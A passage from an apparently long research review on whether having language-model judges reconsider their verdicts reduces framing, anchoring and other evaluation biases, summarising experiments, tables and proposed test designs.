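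But a model's memory of its training data can also lower returns. Glasserman and Lin (2023), in *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, had GPT-3.5 score stock headlines with and without the company's name. On headlines from its training period, hiding the names raised the average daily return from 0.107 to 0.138 percent in one news collection and from 0.251 to 0.310 percent in another, although the second difference was only borderline significant. In one case, the model rated Pfizer's plan to buy Allergan as bad for Allergan's shares when it saw the names, and as good when Allergan's name was hidden. The shares rose 6 percent at first, but the deal collapsed six months later, and knowledge of the collapse may have made the short-term forecast worse. The overlap with the training period therefore makes the gold result unreliable, but it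 doesn't show that the true return was lower.

Telling the model to behave as if it were still 2018 probably would not have solved the problem. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, gave GPT-5 such an instruction for questions about past prices and economic data. The rate at which it claimed to already know the outcome fell from 39 to 1 percent, but its accuracy barely changed. Separate results for the periods before and after September 2021 would have been more informative, although the later period lasts only 21 months. Stated cutoffs are only a guide, since Qian and colleagues found that Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy on such facts fell to chance after mid-2021, more than two years before its stated cutoff.

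### A test that would isolate the second look

The study does show that GPT-3.5 could give factual gold reports scores that varied with the prompt, whereas Liu and colleagues say older sentiment models usually rate such reports as neutral. Classification, rethinking and the 20-score rule together also beat buy and hold in this period, before costs. These results were a reasonable basis for further research, but not for the claim about framing.

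A paired test of that claim would use gold stories from after the model's training cutoff, or invented ones. If gold gained $40 and then lost $10, one headline could read "Gold keeps three-quarters of its gain" and the other "Gold gives up a quarter of its gain". The model would score each version in a separate conversation.

It would then produce a second score in one of four ways:

- It scores the story again in a fresh run, with the original question.
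- It scores the story in a fresh run, with a question about the long-term effect.
- It reviews its first score, with the original question.
- It reviews its first score, with a question about the long-term effect.

All four would use the same classification step, and the researchers could repeat the experiment without it. Comparing fresh scores with reviewed scores under the same question separates the second look from both random variation and the change of standard. If $G$ is the framing effect, then

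$$\text{benefit of the second look} = |G_{\text{fresh}}| - |G_{\text{reviewed}}|$$

If the gap were 0.38 after fresh scoring and 0.25 after a review, the review would have reduced the framing effect by 0.13. The researchers would also need stories whose facts clearly help or hurt the gold price, to check that the reviewed scores still differ between the two.

The number of stories needed to detect the benefit depends on how much it varies from story to story. If the benefit has a standard deviation of 0.3, detecting an average benefit of 0.05 with 80 percent probability takes about 280 stories, while detecting an average of 0.13 takes about 40.

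To compare returns as well, researchers could apply one trading rule to all the scores, with thresholds fixed beforehand and costs deducted. *How Execution Assumptions Change Short-Horizon Sharpe Rankings* (2026) similarly runs twelve trading policies on identical market prices and changes only how orders are filled. Returns would still be a weaker measure than the paired difference, because the gold price moves for many reasons unrelated to how a journalist words a story.

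## Does a second look reduce bias in controlled tests?

A second look makes judge models more accurate in most controlled tests of bias. It is harder to tell whether it also makes them less biased, because few of these tests show a judge the same content under two frames. In the most useful test that does, a plain second look usually narrowed the gap between frames but sometimes widened it.

### Three judges and seven biases

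*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared a second look with an advance warning. The judges were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and two open models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Google's Gemma 4 26B.

The judges chose between answers in seven tests of 500 cases each. Four of the tests came from a 2025 study by Yang and colleagues. They measure whether a judge favours the answer listed first, the longer answer, the answer that most people supposedly prefer, or the answer with a positive tone.

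Yin and colleagues built the other three by having another model rewrite the answers. The model added invented citations, a tone of certainty or textbook formatting to the wrong answers, and made the right answers casual, hesitant or plain. One question asks what happens if you leave a phone charging past 100 percent. The right answer is that nothing in particular happens. The wrong answer says that phones die and cites a 2021 paper by "Sokolov et al." as evidence.

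Each judge worked under four conditions:

- With the standard prompt, it chose an answer without explaining why. This prompt already told it to avoid bias and be objective.
- With an advance warning, the prompt also described the bias and told the judge to ignore it.
- With a second look, the model received its verdict and a definition of the bias, and reasoned step by step about whether the verdict showed that bias. It then received the verdict again, together with this analysis, and made a final choice.
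- With an external critic, a small model that Yang and colleagues had trained to detect bias wrote the analysis instead.

The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts, except for position, where it gives the percentage of cases in which the judge chose the same answer in both orders. Each cell lists the results for the standard prompt, the advance warning and the second look, in that order.

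| Bias | Claude Opus 4.6 | gpt-oss-120b | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 87.4 / 85.6 / 91.8 | 80.0 / 83.9 / 78.2 | 83.7 / 86.4 / 87.8 |
| Length | 94.0 / 95.2 / 98.6 | 95.0 / 94.4 / 95.8 | 76.4 / 75.4 / 91.6 |
| Majority opinion | 95.4 / 96.8 / 97.4 | 88.4 / 89.0 / 92.8 | 90.2 / 95.8 / 96.2 |
| Sentiment | 86.4 / 90.8 / 89.8 | 86.2 / 86.0 / 89.4 | 78.9 / 81.2 / 82.5 |
| Authority | 78.8 / 90.6 / 84.4 | 71.2 / 82.8 / 82.4 | 51.0 / 74.8 / 65.6 |
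| Confidence | 99.0 / 99.0 / 99.4 | 92.4 / 96.0 / 96.2 | 92.8 / 96.4 / 96.2 |
| Formatting | 97.6 / 96.8 / 98.4 | 95.2 / 94.6 / 97.2 | 91.2 / 90.8 / 95.6 |

The second look improved results in 20 of the 21 combinations of model and bias, and the average change was 4.6 points. The exception was gpt-oss-120b on position bias. The advance warning improved results in 13 combinations, left one unchanged and worsened seven, six of those by a point or less. Its average gain was 3.4 points, and two-thirds of that came from the authority test.

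Of the 20 improvements after a second look, three are net gains of only two to four cases out of 500, which could easily be chance. The other 17 are net gains of at least ten cases and occur in all three models, so chance is unlikely to explain the overall pattern.

The external critic was less reliable. On the three biases its training had not covered, it did worse than the standard prompt in five of the nine combinations of judge and bias. It also made all three judges less consistent on position, even though its training had covered that bias. Gemma's consistency fell from 83.7 to 60.4 percent.

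### Sentiment and authority

The sentiment test comes closest to testing framing. The judge picks the most accurate answer to a science question, and the bias is a preference for positively worded options. A second look raised accuracy by 3.2 to 3.6 points in all three models, which removed about a quarter of Claude's errors and a sixth of Gemma's. The advance warning helped Claude slightly more than the second look did, helped Gemma slightly less, and gave gpt-oss no useful gain.

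Tone does not explain all of these errors, however, because a judge can also get a science question wrong when it lacks the relevant knowledge. Yin and colleagues report no results for the same questions with neutral wording, so tone could account for most of Claude's 13.6 percent error rate or very little of it. The second look may therefore have removed nearly all of the effect of tone or only a small part.

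On the authority test, Claude got 106 of the 500 cases wrong with the standard prompt. The advance warning corrected 62 of them, and the second look corrected only 28. The second look didn't change any correct verdicts to wrong ones, but the warning appears to have changed three, judging by the accuracy figures.

The wording of the review explains much of the difference. The judge was asked whether its verdict showed bias, rather than which answer was correct, and was told to say no unless there was clear, specific evidence. For example, one question asks what link Andrew Wakefield's *Lancet* paper on autism confirmed. The right answer expresses doubt that any link exists, and the wrong one states that Wakefield documented a link with vaccination. The judge chose the wrong answer. When reviewing its choice, it noted that the paper was fraudulent but said it had chosen the answer for its relevance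 to the question. It found no authority bias and kept the wrong answer.

A judge can make errors unrelated to the bias under review, and checking only for that bias will not correct them.

### An unnamed bias and another model's verdict

An operator often doesn't know which bias to look for, so Yin and colleagues gave Claude two less specific reviews. They asked about "any systematic bias" in one, and in the other they defined all seven biases without saying which one applied.

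Averaged over the seven tests, the specific review raised Claude's results by 3.1 points, the list of seven by 2.1 and the general question by 1.8. The general question thus achieved only a little over half the gain of the specific review, though Yin and colleagues call it nearly as effective. Results varied widely between biases. On sentiment, the general question did as well as the specific review, with 90.2 percent correct against 89.8. On length, it raised accuracy only from 94.0 to 94.8 percent, while the specific review reached 98.6.

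Another test checked whether Claude was reluctant to criticise its own work. The review described the verdict as Claude's own in one version and as a different model's in the other. The results never differed by more than 0.8 points, so Claude was not held back by reluctance to criticise its own verdict.

Claude may still have anchored on the first verdict, which it saw in both versions. Testing for this would require another version in which the judge receives the definition of the bias and reasons about the answers without seeing the first verdict.

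### When the cue always marks the wrong answer

In the three tests that Yin and colleagues built, the misleading cue always accompanies the wrong answer. A judge could score 100 percent on the authority test by always picking the answer without citations, without assessing the content. A rise in accuracy could therefore mean that the judge has begun to ignore citations, as an operator wants, or that it has overcorrected and begun to penalize answers that have them.

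A balanced test would attach the cue to the right answer in half of the cases. The pull of the cue is then

$$\text{pull} = \text{accuracy with the cue on the right answer} - \text{accuracy with the cue on the wrong answer}$$

and an unbiased judge has a pull of zero. In the table below, the figures for cues on wrong answers are Claude's actual results on the authority test, rounded. The figures for cues on right answers are invented.

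| Judge | Cue on wrong answer | Cue on right answer | Average | Pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | 79% | 97% | 88% | +18 |
| After the warning, if it ignores citations | 91% | 91% | 91% | 0 |
| After the warning, if it penalises citations | 91% | 73% | 82% | −18 |

When cues such as citations appear only on wrong answers, the test can't distinguish a judge that responds to the warning by ignoring citations from one that starts penalising them. The judge that penalises citations is as biased as before and less accurate overall. It would also do badly in ordinary use, where a citation is often a sign that somebody checked the claim.

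The advance warnings are especially open to this objection. The authority warning told the judge that an answer that sounded casual or unsure might still be correct. In this test such answers were always correct, so the warning nearly revealed which answer to choose.

The position test avoids the problem because it presents the same two answers in both orders, so a judge that started to penalise the first answer would give inconsistent verdicts when the order changed. The second look raised Claude's score by 4.4 points and Gemma's by 4.1, but lowered gpt-oss's by 1.8. These results are less impressive than 20 out of 21, but they are better evidence that a second look can reduce a bias.

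### Less bias or more reasoning?

A second look also gives the judge more time to think. In the standard prompt, Yin and colleagues told the judge not to explain its choice, but in the review they asked it to reason step by step. The models may have reasoned before their first verdicts too, because the experiment used their default settings. Still, some of the gain may come from the extra thinking rather than from looking for bias. A control condition could test this by asking the judge to reconsider step by step without mentioning bias.

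Liu, AlDahoul and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Reflection Makes Large Language Models Safer, Less Biased, and Ideologically Neutral*, found a case where extra reasoning explains almost all of the improvement seen after review. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash solved 37.3 percent of a set of school maths problems when asked only for the answer, and 88.1 percent after critically reviewing its answers. But it solved 93.1 percent when it wrote out its reasoning from the start, without reviewing its answers.

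In the reasoning tests, reflection added little or nothing to chain of thought. On medical exam questions, the best review prompt raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 62.1 to 63.7 percent, and another prompt lowered it to 52.5 percent. On the maths problems, the models and prompts that changed many wrong answers also tended to change many right ones.

Reflection was more useful for finding bias. Liu and colleagues assembled 2,000 responses, half of which needlessly used "he" or "she" for an unspecified member of a profession. When GPT-4o-mini reviewed them, it flagged 77.0 percent of the biased responses and cleared 94.3 percent of the others. In a similar test of political slant, it flagged every partisan response and cleared 87.7 percent of the moderate ones. Liu and colleagues describe these results as 77 and 100 percent reductions in bias, which assumes that someone removes or corrects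 every flagged response.

They suggest that reflection works best when a model has two goals and pursuing the first leads it to neglect the second. For example, a model asked to describe a plumber may complete the description but fail to keep it neutral. Reflection is less promising for scoring news. A reviewer can see a needless "he" in a description, but can't tell from a severity rating of 4.2 whether the headline's wording raised it.

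The wording of the review question had its own framing effect. The table gives the percentage of biased responses that two models flagged under each wording.

| Question about the response | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Is it gender biased? | 77.0% | 24.7% |
| Is it gender unbiased? | 46.6% | 44.2% |
| Is it gender biased or unbiased? | 50.4% | 34.0% |
| What is the probability of each? | 9.6% | 24.7% |

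Replacing "biased" with "unbiased" lowered GPT-4o-mini's score by 30 points and raised Gemini's by nearly 20, so neither wording is better in general. The small model Llama 3.2 3B was of little use with any of the wordings. With the first three, it flagged about half of the unbiased responses and fewer than 40 percent of the biased ones.

Liu and colleagues also compared having a model review its response with having it check only the request, which is closer to an advance warning. The task was to translate French sentences, about half of them offensive, and block the offensive ones. At its best, GPT-4o-mini blocked about 75 percent of the offensive sentences with either method, but it let through 97.8 percent of the harmless ones when it reviewed its translation and only 82.9 percent when it checked the request. Gemini did better when it checked the request, so the better method depended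 on the model, as it did with Yin and colleagues' judges.

### Judges that reason before they answer

Misleading statements can sway even models that reason before answering. In *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025) added such statements to questions given to two DeepSeek reasoning models and three ordinary models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3). One statement falsely claimed that most people had chosen a particular answer, which was in fact wrong. On one set of paired responses, this claim lowered the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1, the stronger reasoning model, from 73 to 37 percent.

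The researchers then told the judges to reflect on their reasoning, check whether it was biased and adjust it if so. The judges received this instruction before judging, so it resembled a warning that named no specific bias rather than a second look. The researchers compared it with a warning that described each bias.

The table gives average accuracy for the five models. The paired responses come from a dataset in which one response in each pair is known to be better. The chemistry questions have ten options each.

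| Misleading statement and task | Without it | With it | With reflection | With specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False majority, paired responses | 64% | 47% | 57% | 66% |
| False majority, chemistry | 50% | 50% | 58% | 48% |
| False expert, paired responses | 65% | 64% | 65% | 66% |
| False expert, chemistry | 55% | 39% | 55% | 53% |

Wang and colleagues report that reflection reduced bias by up to 10 percent on paired responses and 16 percent on factual questions. These figures are the gains of 10 and 16 percentage points in the first and last rows. Reflection recovered more than half of the loss caused by the false majority on paired responses, and it returned accuracy in chemistry to its original level after the false expert had lowered it.

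In chemistry, the false majority did not lower the models' accuracy on average, yet reflection still raised it by 8 points. That gain is hard to explain as a reduction in bias, since there was no average loss to recover. The prompt may simply have made the models more careful at chemistry, and if so, that may also explain part of the 16-point gain. Running the reflection prompt on questions without a misleading statement would have shown whether this explanation is right.

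The baseline scores also vary more than they should. DeepSeek-R1 answered 76 percent of the chemistry questions correctly in the majority experiment and 91 percent in the expert experiment, with no misleading statement in either case. A difference of a few points between prompts is therefore weak evidence.

Across the four rows of the table, reflection improved the two reasoning models by an average of 8.8 points and the three ordinary models by 8.0. This difference barely supports Wang and colleagues' conclusion that reflection is particularly effective for reasoning models.

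Wang and colleagues also found a new kind of error, in which the DeepSeek models favoured whichever response came last. They suspected that the models were treating the earlier text as reasoning and the later text as its conclusion. To test this, they inserted "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between the two responses. The preference for the later response grew, although the phrase contains no reasoning.

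The follow-up study, *Towards Evaluating Fake Reasoning Bias in Language Models* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025), extended the test to 17 models from DeepSeek, OpenAI and Alibaba's Qwen family. Short phrases such as "let me think", placed just before the wrong answer, lowered accuracy by 10 to 15 percent on the most vulnerable sets of paired responses and by 2 to 9 percent on factual questions. The accuracy of OpenAI's reasoning model o1 fell from 0.79 to 0.65 on paired responses. Ordinary models kept their original verdict about 10 percent more often than reasoning models.

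Wang and colleagues also placed fabricated arguments for the wrong answer after both options. A single sentence claiming that most experts agreed misled the models most. Longer arguments had less effect, as did a passage written to look like reconsideration before settling on the wrong answer. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, sometimes repeated the fabricated text almost word for word in their written reasoning, as if it were their own analysis.

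Prompts that asked for reflection or warned of the problem raised accuracy by up to 10 percent on chemistry questions. They helped little with paired responses, where reflection sometimes made reasoning models less accurate.

These results suggest a weakness in the second look. In its last step, the judge receives a paragraph of reflection and gives a final verdict. If the judge gives weight to text because it resembles reflection, it may follow a poor analysis as readily as a good one. Yin and colleagues could test this by replacing some of the analyses with empty ones of the same length and tone.

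### Varying the frame

The experiments so far mostly measure accuracy under a single misleading presentation. In *DeFrame*, a study of social stereotypes, Lim, Kim and Whang (2026) instead asked models questions in two opposite frames and measured the gap between them. In one story, a man and a woman are the last two people at a party. The positive question asks who was acting calmly and reasonably, and the negative question asks who was acting irrationally. The story doesn't say, so the right answer to both is that nobody can tell.

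The study scores bias from −100 to 100. A score above zero means that a model's answers lean towards the stereotype, and a score below zero means that they lean against it. Framing disparity is the difference between the scores under the two frames:

$$\text{framing disparity} = \text{bias}_{+} - \text{bias}_{-}$$

A single average can hide a large framing effect. On questions about disability, Qwen 2.5 7B scored −6.3 under the positive frame and 27.3 under the negative one, a gap of 33.7 points, but its average was a modest 10.5. An auditor who used only positive questions would have found a slight lean against the stereotype.

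The average can also fall while the gap between frames stays about the same. This happened with Llama 3.2 3B in a test that counted harmful replies to loaded questions, such as why men are always so logical or why women are always so emotional. An existing method that has the model refine its own answer lowered the share of harmful replies from about 8.8 to 6.7 percent under the positive frame and from 3.5 to 1.3 percent under the negative one. The average fell by about a third, but the gap stayed at about 5.4 points.

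Lim and colleagues attribute such results to existing methods working from one frame at a time. A model that sees only the question about irrational behaviour can try to be fair, but it has no other framing of the question to keep its answer consistent with.

Their own procedure, DeFrame, supplies the missing frame. It takes four model calls:

1. The model answers the question as written.
2. It rewrites the question in the opposite frame, for instance by changing "irrationally" to "calmly", and leaves everything else alone.
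3. It reads both versions and writes a one-paragraph guideline for answering them consistently. The guideline must rule out identity as a reason and recommend an answer such as "cannot determine" when the evidence is insufficient.
4. It checks its first answer against the guideline and revises it if necessary.

Across eight open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, DeFrame reduced the average bias on the stereotype questions by 93 percent and the framing disparity by 92 percent.

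Lim and colleagues also added the steps one at a time for four of the models, which isolates the effect of a plain second look. The table shows the results for Gemma 3 4B on questions about gender. In the last three rows, the scores for each frame are calculated from the published averages and gaps.

| Procedure | Positive frame | Negative frame | Average | Size of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer only | 13.8 | 20.6 | 17.2 | 6.7 |
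| Second look | −1.1 | 10.6 | 4.8 | 11.7 |
| Second look with a guideline | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Full DeFrame | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

The plain second look made Gemma less biased under each frame but less consistent between frames, because it corrected the answers to positive questions more thoroughly than the answers to negative ones.

Gemma's gender result is unusual. Across four models and four sets of questions, the plain second look narrowed the gap in 13 of 16 comparisons. For Qwen 2.5 7B on disability, the gap shrank from 33.7 points to 0.3. These results are the most direct evidence here that a second look can reduce a framing effect, and they are more favourable than the paper's emphasis on DeFrame suggests. Adding the opposite frame still helped. The full procedure had a smaller gap than the guideline-only version in all 16 comparisons, although some differences were tiny.

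These stereotype questions have a weakness similar to the one in Yin and colleagues' new tests, because the right answer is always that nobody can tell. A model that gave this answer to every question would show no bias and no framing disparity, and the DeFrame guideline recommends it whenever evidence is lacking. Lim and colleagues left out the stories in the original set that do supply the answer, so their results do not show whether the procedure makes models decline questions they could have answered.

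A third set of questions requires the model to make a yes-or-no decision about a person, for example whether an insurer should approve a claim or, in the opposite frame, reject it. The study measures how differently the model treats women and men. DeFrame narrowed the gap in this measure between frames in five of the eight models and widened it in three. The average gap fell by more than half, but nearly all of that drop came from Qwen 2.5 7B. Without that model, the average fell only from 0.08 to 0.07 on the study's scale.

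Those decisions are the part of the study most like scoring a text, but the frame is still in the question, where a model can reverse it by swapping one phrase for its opposite. News is harder to reframe. A judge that reads "Miner cuts 8 percent of its staff" can work out by subtraction that 92 percent remain, but "Horror blaze rips through textile plant" has no opposite that describes the same fire. The judge would have to write a neutral version and decide for itself which words state facts.

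## When does a second look leave the bias in place or make judgments worse?

A second look leaves a bias in place when the model stays too close to the score it is reviewing, and it makes judgements worse when the model introduces more errors than it corrects. Researchers have found both problems in tests with scores, labels, maths problems and program code. Which one occurs often depends on how the review prompt is worded.

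### An earlier score in the prompt

A model taking a second look can see its first score, which may act as an anchor. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) measured the influence of an earlier score by giving judge models one unrelated to the text.

They used 20 texts, five each for summarisation, code review, creative writing and factual questions. GPT-5.2 wrote the texts to a competent but unexceptional standard. Eight judges scored each text from 0 to 5 under three conditions:

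- The prompt contained only the task, the text and the marking criteria.
- The prompt also described the text as a revision.
- The prompt described the text as a revision and added an attempt number and an earlier score.

The earlier score was a random number from 0 to 3.99, below the 4.0 needed for acceptance. Kapetanovic and colleagues had in mind a workflow that re-evaluates only rejected drafts.

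The table compares the third condition with the first. The last column shows the change in the share of texts that reached 4.0.

| Judge | Change in score | 95% interval | Change in acceptance (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −1.14 to −0.25 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −0.46 to −0.36 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −0.33 to −0.22 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −0.30 to −0.21 | −3.1 |
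| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.23 | −0.32 to −0.15 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −0.13 to −0.00 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | −0.05 to −0.00 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | −0.05 to +0.04 | +4.2 |

Seven of the eight intervals lie below zero. All eight come from resampling the 20 texts rather than the 185,271 valid responses. The average fall was only 0.05 points for code review, compared with 0.28 to 0.34 for the other three tasks.

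Some of this may not be anchoring in the usual sense. An anchor of 1.0 should lower a score more than an anchor of 3.9 does, but when GPT-4.1 scored one piece of creative writing, the value of the earlier score made almost no difference. Its average score was 5.00 with no added information, 4.80 when the prompt described the text as a revision, and 4.36 when the prompt also included an earlier score. The probability that the score began with a 5 fell from 93 percent to almost zero, whether the earlier score was 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 or 3.9.

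GPT-4.1 may have treated the earlier rejection as a sign of a weak text. That inference would be reasonable in ordinary use, since nothing indicated to the judge that the score was random. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of the earlier score from that of the attempt number, because the two always appeared together.

### Reasoning and warnings against the anchor

Kapetanovic and colleagues then tried two remedies on one summary, again with GPT-4.1. One was chain of thought, with a separate analysis of each marking criterion. The other was a warning to disregard earlier scores, attempt numbers and revision notes.

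| Prompt | Score without anchor | Score with anchor | Shift | Effect of raising the anchor by one point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4.25 | 3.82 | −0.43 | +0.27 |
| Chain of thought | 4.46 | 3.83 | −0.63 | +0.51 |
| Warning | 4.50 | 4.04 | −0.46 | −0.01 |

On this text, an earlier score one point higher raised the new score by 0.27 points under the standard prompt. The warning removed that dependence but not the overall drop in scores. Chain of thought made the shift larger because, compared with the standard prompt, it raised the score when there was no anchor but barely changed it when there was one.

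The warning worked better on a labelling task. A company's small classifier had sorted 441 marketing messages into three classes, including compliant and prohibited, and people had supplied the correct labels. For 219 messages that the classifier had labelled correctly, the researchers gave GPT-4.1 a wrong label as the earlier verdict.

| Prompt | Accuracy without earlier label | Accuracy with wrong label | Right answers that changed to the wrong label |
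|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.3% | 68.5% | 17 of 167 |
| Chain of thought | 68.0% | 62.6% | 20 of 149 |
| Warning | 74.4% | 74.4% | 7 of 163 |

The warning removed the average loss of accuracy, although the 95 percent interval runs from a loss of 5.0 points to a gain of 4.6. Seven right answers still changed to the wrong label, so corrected labels on other messages must have offset them.

The classifier had mislabeled the remaining 222 messages. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6 percent of these errors when it did not see the old label and 11.3 percent when it did. With the warning, it corrected 29.7 and 22.5 percent, respectively. The warning therefore doubled the number of errors GPT-4.1 corrected when it saw the old label, but the label still prevented some corrections.

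### From somebody else's score to the model's own

Kapetanovic and colleagues presented the anchor as an earlier evaluation and never told the judge that the score was its own, so applying their results to a second look is an inference. Unlike a random number, a model's first score also contains information about the text, so staying fairly close to it can be sensible.

The inference is still plausible. When Yin and colleagues asked Claude to review a verdict, attributing the verdict to Claude rather than to another model made almost no difference.

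A simple calculation shows how an anchor could preserve a framing effect. Suppose the reviewed score is a weighted average of the first score and the score the model would give if it reflected without seeing the first one. The framing effect is then

$$G_{\text{reviewed}} = w\,G_{\text{first}} + (1-w)\,G_{\text{new}}$$

where $w$ is the weight of the first score and $G_{\text{new}}$ is the framing effect that remains after reflection without an anchor. In the example of the mining company, the first effect was 1.4 points. Even if reflection worked perfectly and $G_{\text{new}}$ were zero, a weight of 0.27 would leave a framing effect of about 0.4 points. A weight of 0.51, as with chain of thought, would leave 0.7. Those weights come from a single summary, so they only illustrate how large the problem could be.

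### Keeping right answers and repairing wrong ones

An anchor has one advantage, which is that it discourages a model from abandoning a right answer. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, separate a model's ability to keep right answers from its ability to repair wrong ones. If $a_0$ is the accuracy before a review, $k$ is the share of right answers the model keeps and $r$ is the share of wrong answers it repairs, then the accuracy afterwards is

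$$a_1 = k\,a_0 + r\,(1 - a_0)$$

Suppose a model keeps 95 percent of its right answers and repairs 20 percent of its wrong ones. If it starts at 60 percent accuracy, a review raises it to 65 percent. If it starts at 90 percent, the same review lowers it to 87.5 percent, because there are more right answers to lose and fewer wrong ones to repair. The break-even accuracy is

$$a^* = \frac{r}{1 - k + r}$$

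which is 80 percent in this example. Repeated reviews move the accuracy towards that level from either side:

$$a_t = a^* - (k - r)^t\,(a^* - a_0)$$

Yang and colleagues checked this formula on eight models and eight sets of questions by asking each question again for five rounds. The predicted accuracy closely matched the actual accuracy. When they changed the starting accuracy, the final accuracy stayed the same. They tested older models, such as GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 8B, but the arithmetic of a single review applies to any model.

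An operator can measure $k$ and $r$ on a sample of texts with known answers. In Yin and colleagues' authority test, Claude kept all its right verdicts and repaired about a quarter of the wrong ones, so the review could only help. At those rates, the formula predicts perfect accuracy after enough rounds, which is unlikely because the errors left after one review are probably harder to repair than the average error.

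The same arithmetic applies to a framing effect on right-or-wrong verdicts. Suppose a judge is right 90 percent of the time under a helpful frame and 70 percent under a misleading one. If $k$ and $r$ are the same under both frames, one review multiplies the gap by $k - r$. With the values above, the accuracies become 87.5 and 72.5 percent, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to 15 while the average stays at 80 percent.

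But the misleading words are still in the text during the review and may affect it too. If the judge keeps only 90 percent of its right answers under the misleading frame and corrects only 5 percent of its wrong ones, its accuracy under that frame falls to 64.5 percent and the gap widens to 23 points. Such a difference between frames could explain why a plain second look sometimes widened the gap in Lim and colleagues' tests.

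### The dispute over self-correction

The argument about whether models can correct themselves began with reasoning problems. By 2023, several teams had reported large gains from having a model review its answers. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, repeated some of these tests without outside feedback. The model answered a question, looked for problems in its answer, and answered again.

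The table gives the percentage of right answers before the review, after one round and after two.

| Model | School maths | Common-sense questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9 / 75.1 / 74.7 | 75.8 / 38.1 / 41.8 |
| GPT-4 | 95.5 / 91.5 / 89.0 | 82.0 / 79.5 / 80.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 91.5 / 88.0 / 90.0 | 84.0 / 81.5 / 83.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 62.0 / 43.5 / 36.5 | 64.0 / 37.5 / 36.5 |

Accuracy fell in every case. On the maths problems, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three-quarters of the time, but it changed right answers to wrong ones more often than wrong answers to right ones. Accuracy fell more on the common-sense questions because the wrong options often had some connection to the question, which made them easy to switch to.

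Huang and colleagues traced the earlier gains to flaws in the experiments. Some researchers had used the correct answers to decide when to stop, so the model reviewed only its wrong answers. In the formula above, this sets $k$ to 1. With that help, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.8 to 89.7 percent on the common-sense questions. Random guessing could produce most of this gain, because the questions have five options and a model that guessed among the remaining ones after each rejection would reach about 88 percent in two rounds.

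Other researchers had included information in the review prompt that was missing from the first prompt. In one task, a model had to write a text using 20 to 30 given words, but the first prompt didn't clearly tell it to use all of them. Reviewing the text for missing words raised the share of words used from 53.0 to 61.1 percent. When Huang and colleagues stated the requirement in the first prompt, the model used 81.8 percent of the words, and a review then lowered this to 75.1 percent. The gold study had a similar flaw because its review introduced the long-term trend as a new standard.

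A fair test also has to account for the extra model calls. When copies of GPT-3.5 debated maths problems, they reached 83.0 percent accuracy with nine responses per problem. A majority vote among nine independent responses reached 88.2 percent.

### The wording of the review

In a reply, *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024) argued that the review prompt was to blame, because asking a model to "find problems" implies that there are some. In one example, GPT-3.5 was asked where you can find a snake in tall grass and correctly answered "field". When told to find problems with its answer, it noted that snakes also live in forests and switched to "tropical forest". When the prompt only asked whether the response gave the most appropriate answer, the model kept "field".

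They compared three reviews on up to six sets of questions. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Model | Before review | "Find problems" | "Correct or incorrect?" | Neutral wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 74.8 | 69.1 | 73.5 | 75.9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.1 | 80.5 | 86.7 | 89.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 55.2 | 56.0 | 55.8 | 56.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.8 | 62.1 | 71.8 | 74.8 |

The choice of wording changed GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy by 9 points, but the best wording improved on its first answers by only 0.6 points. The other models gained about 1 point. Avoiding a leading question therefore prevented a large loss of accuracy but barely improved on the first answers.

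Liu and colleagues also recommended setting the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, to zero. Temperature cannot be the main explanation for the 2023 results, because Huang and colleagues had already set it to zero for GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2. Huang and colleagues' results support the point about wording more strongly. When they asked GPT-4 Turbo to verify its answer and explain, without suggesting that anything was wrong, its maths accuracy fell by only half a percentage point, or one question in 200. With the same wording, however, Llama 2's accuracy on the common-sense questions still fell from 64 to 24 percent after one round.

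Whether the review gave its verdict or its reasons first also mattered slightly. GPT-3.5 answered 75.4 percent of common-sense questions correctly without written reasoning. Accuracy fell to 74.8 percent when its review gave the verdict first and rose to 75.9 percent when the reasons came first. The model also scored 75.9 percent when it reasoned from the start without a review. These differences amount to only a few questions, but they fit the view that a review helps mainly by adding reasoning.

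In Yin and colleagues' successful reviews, the model had to give its reasoning first and find clear evidence of bias before changing a verdict. These requirements probably left some biased verdicts uncorrected but protected correct ones.

### Later models and planted errors

Newer models are better at correcting errors partway through an answer. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, had seven open models begin solving maths problems. Another model then planted an error in the partial solution, such as changing 1.5 to 15, and the original model continued from there without being told to look for a mistake.

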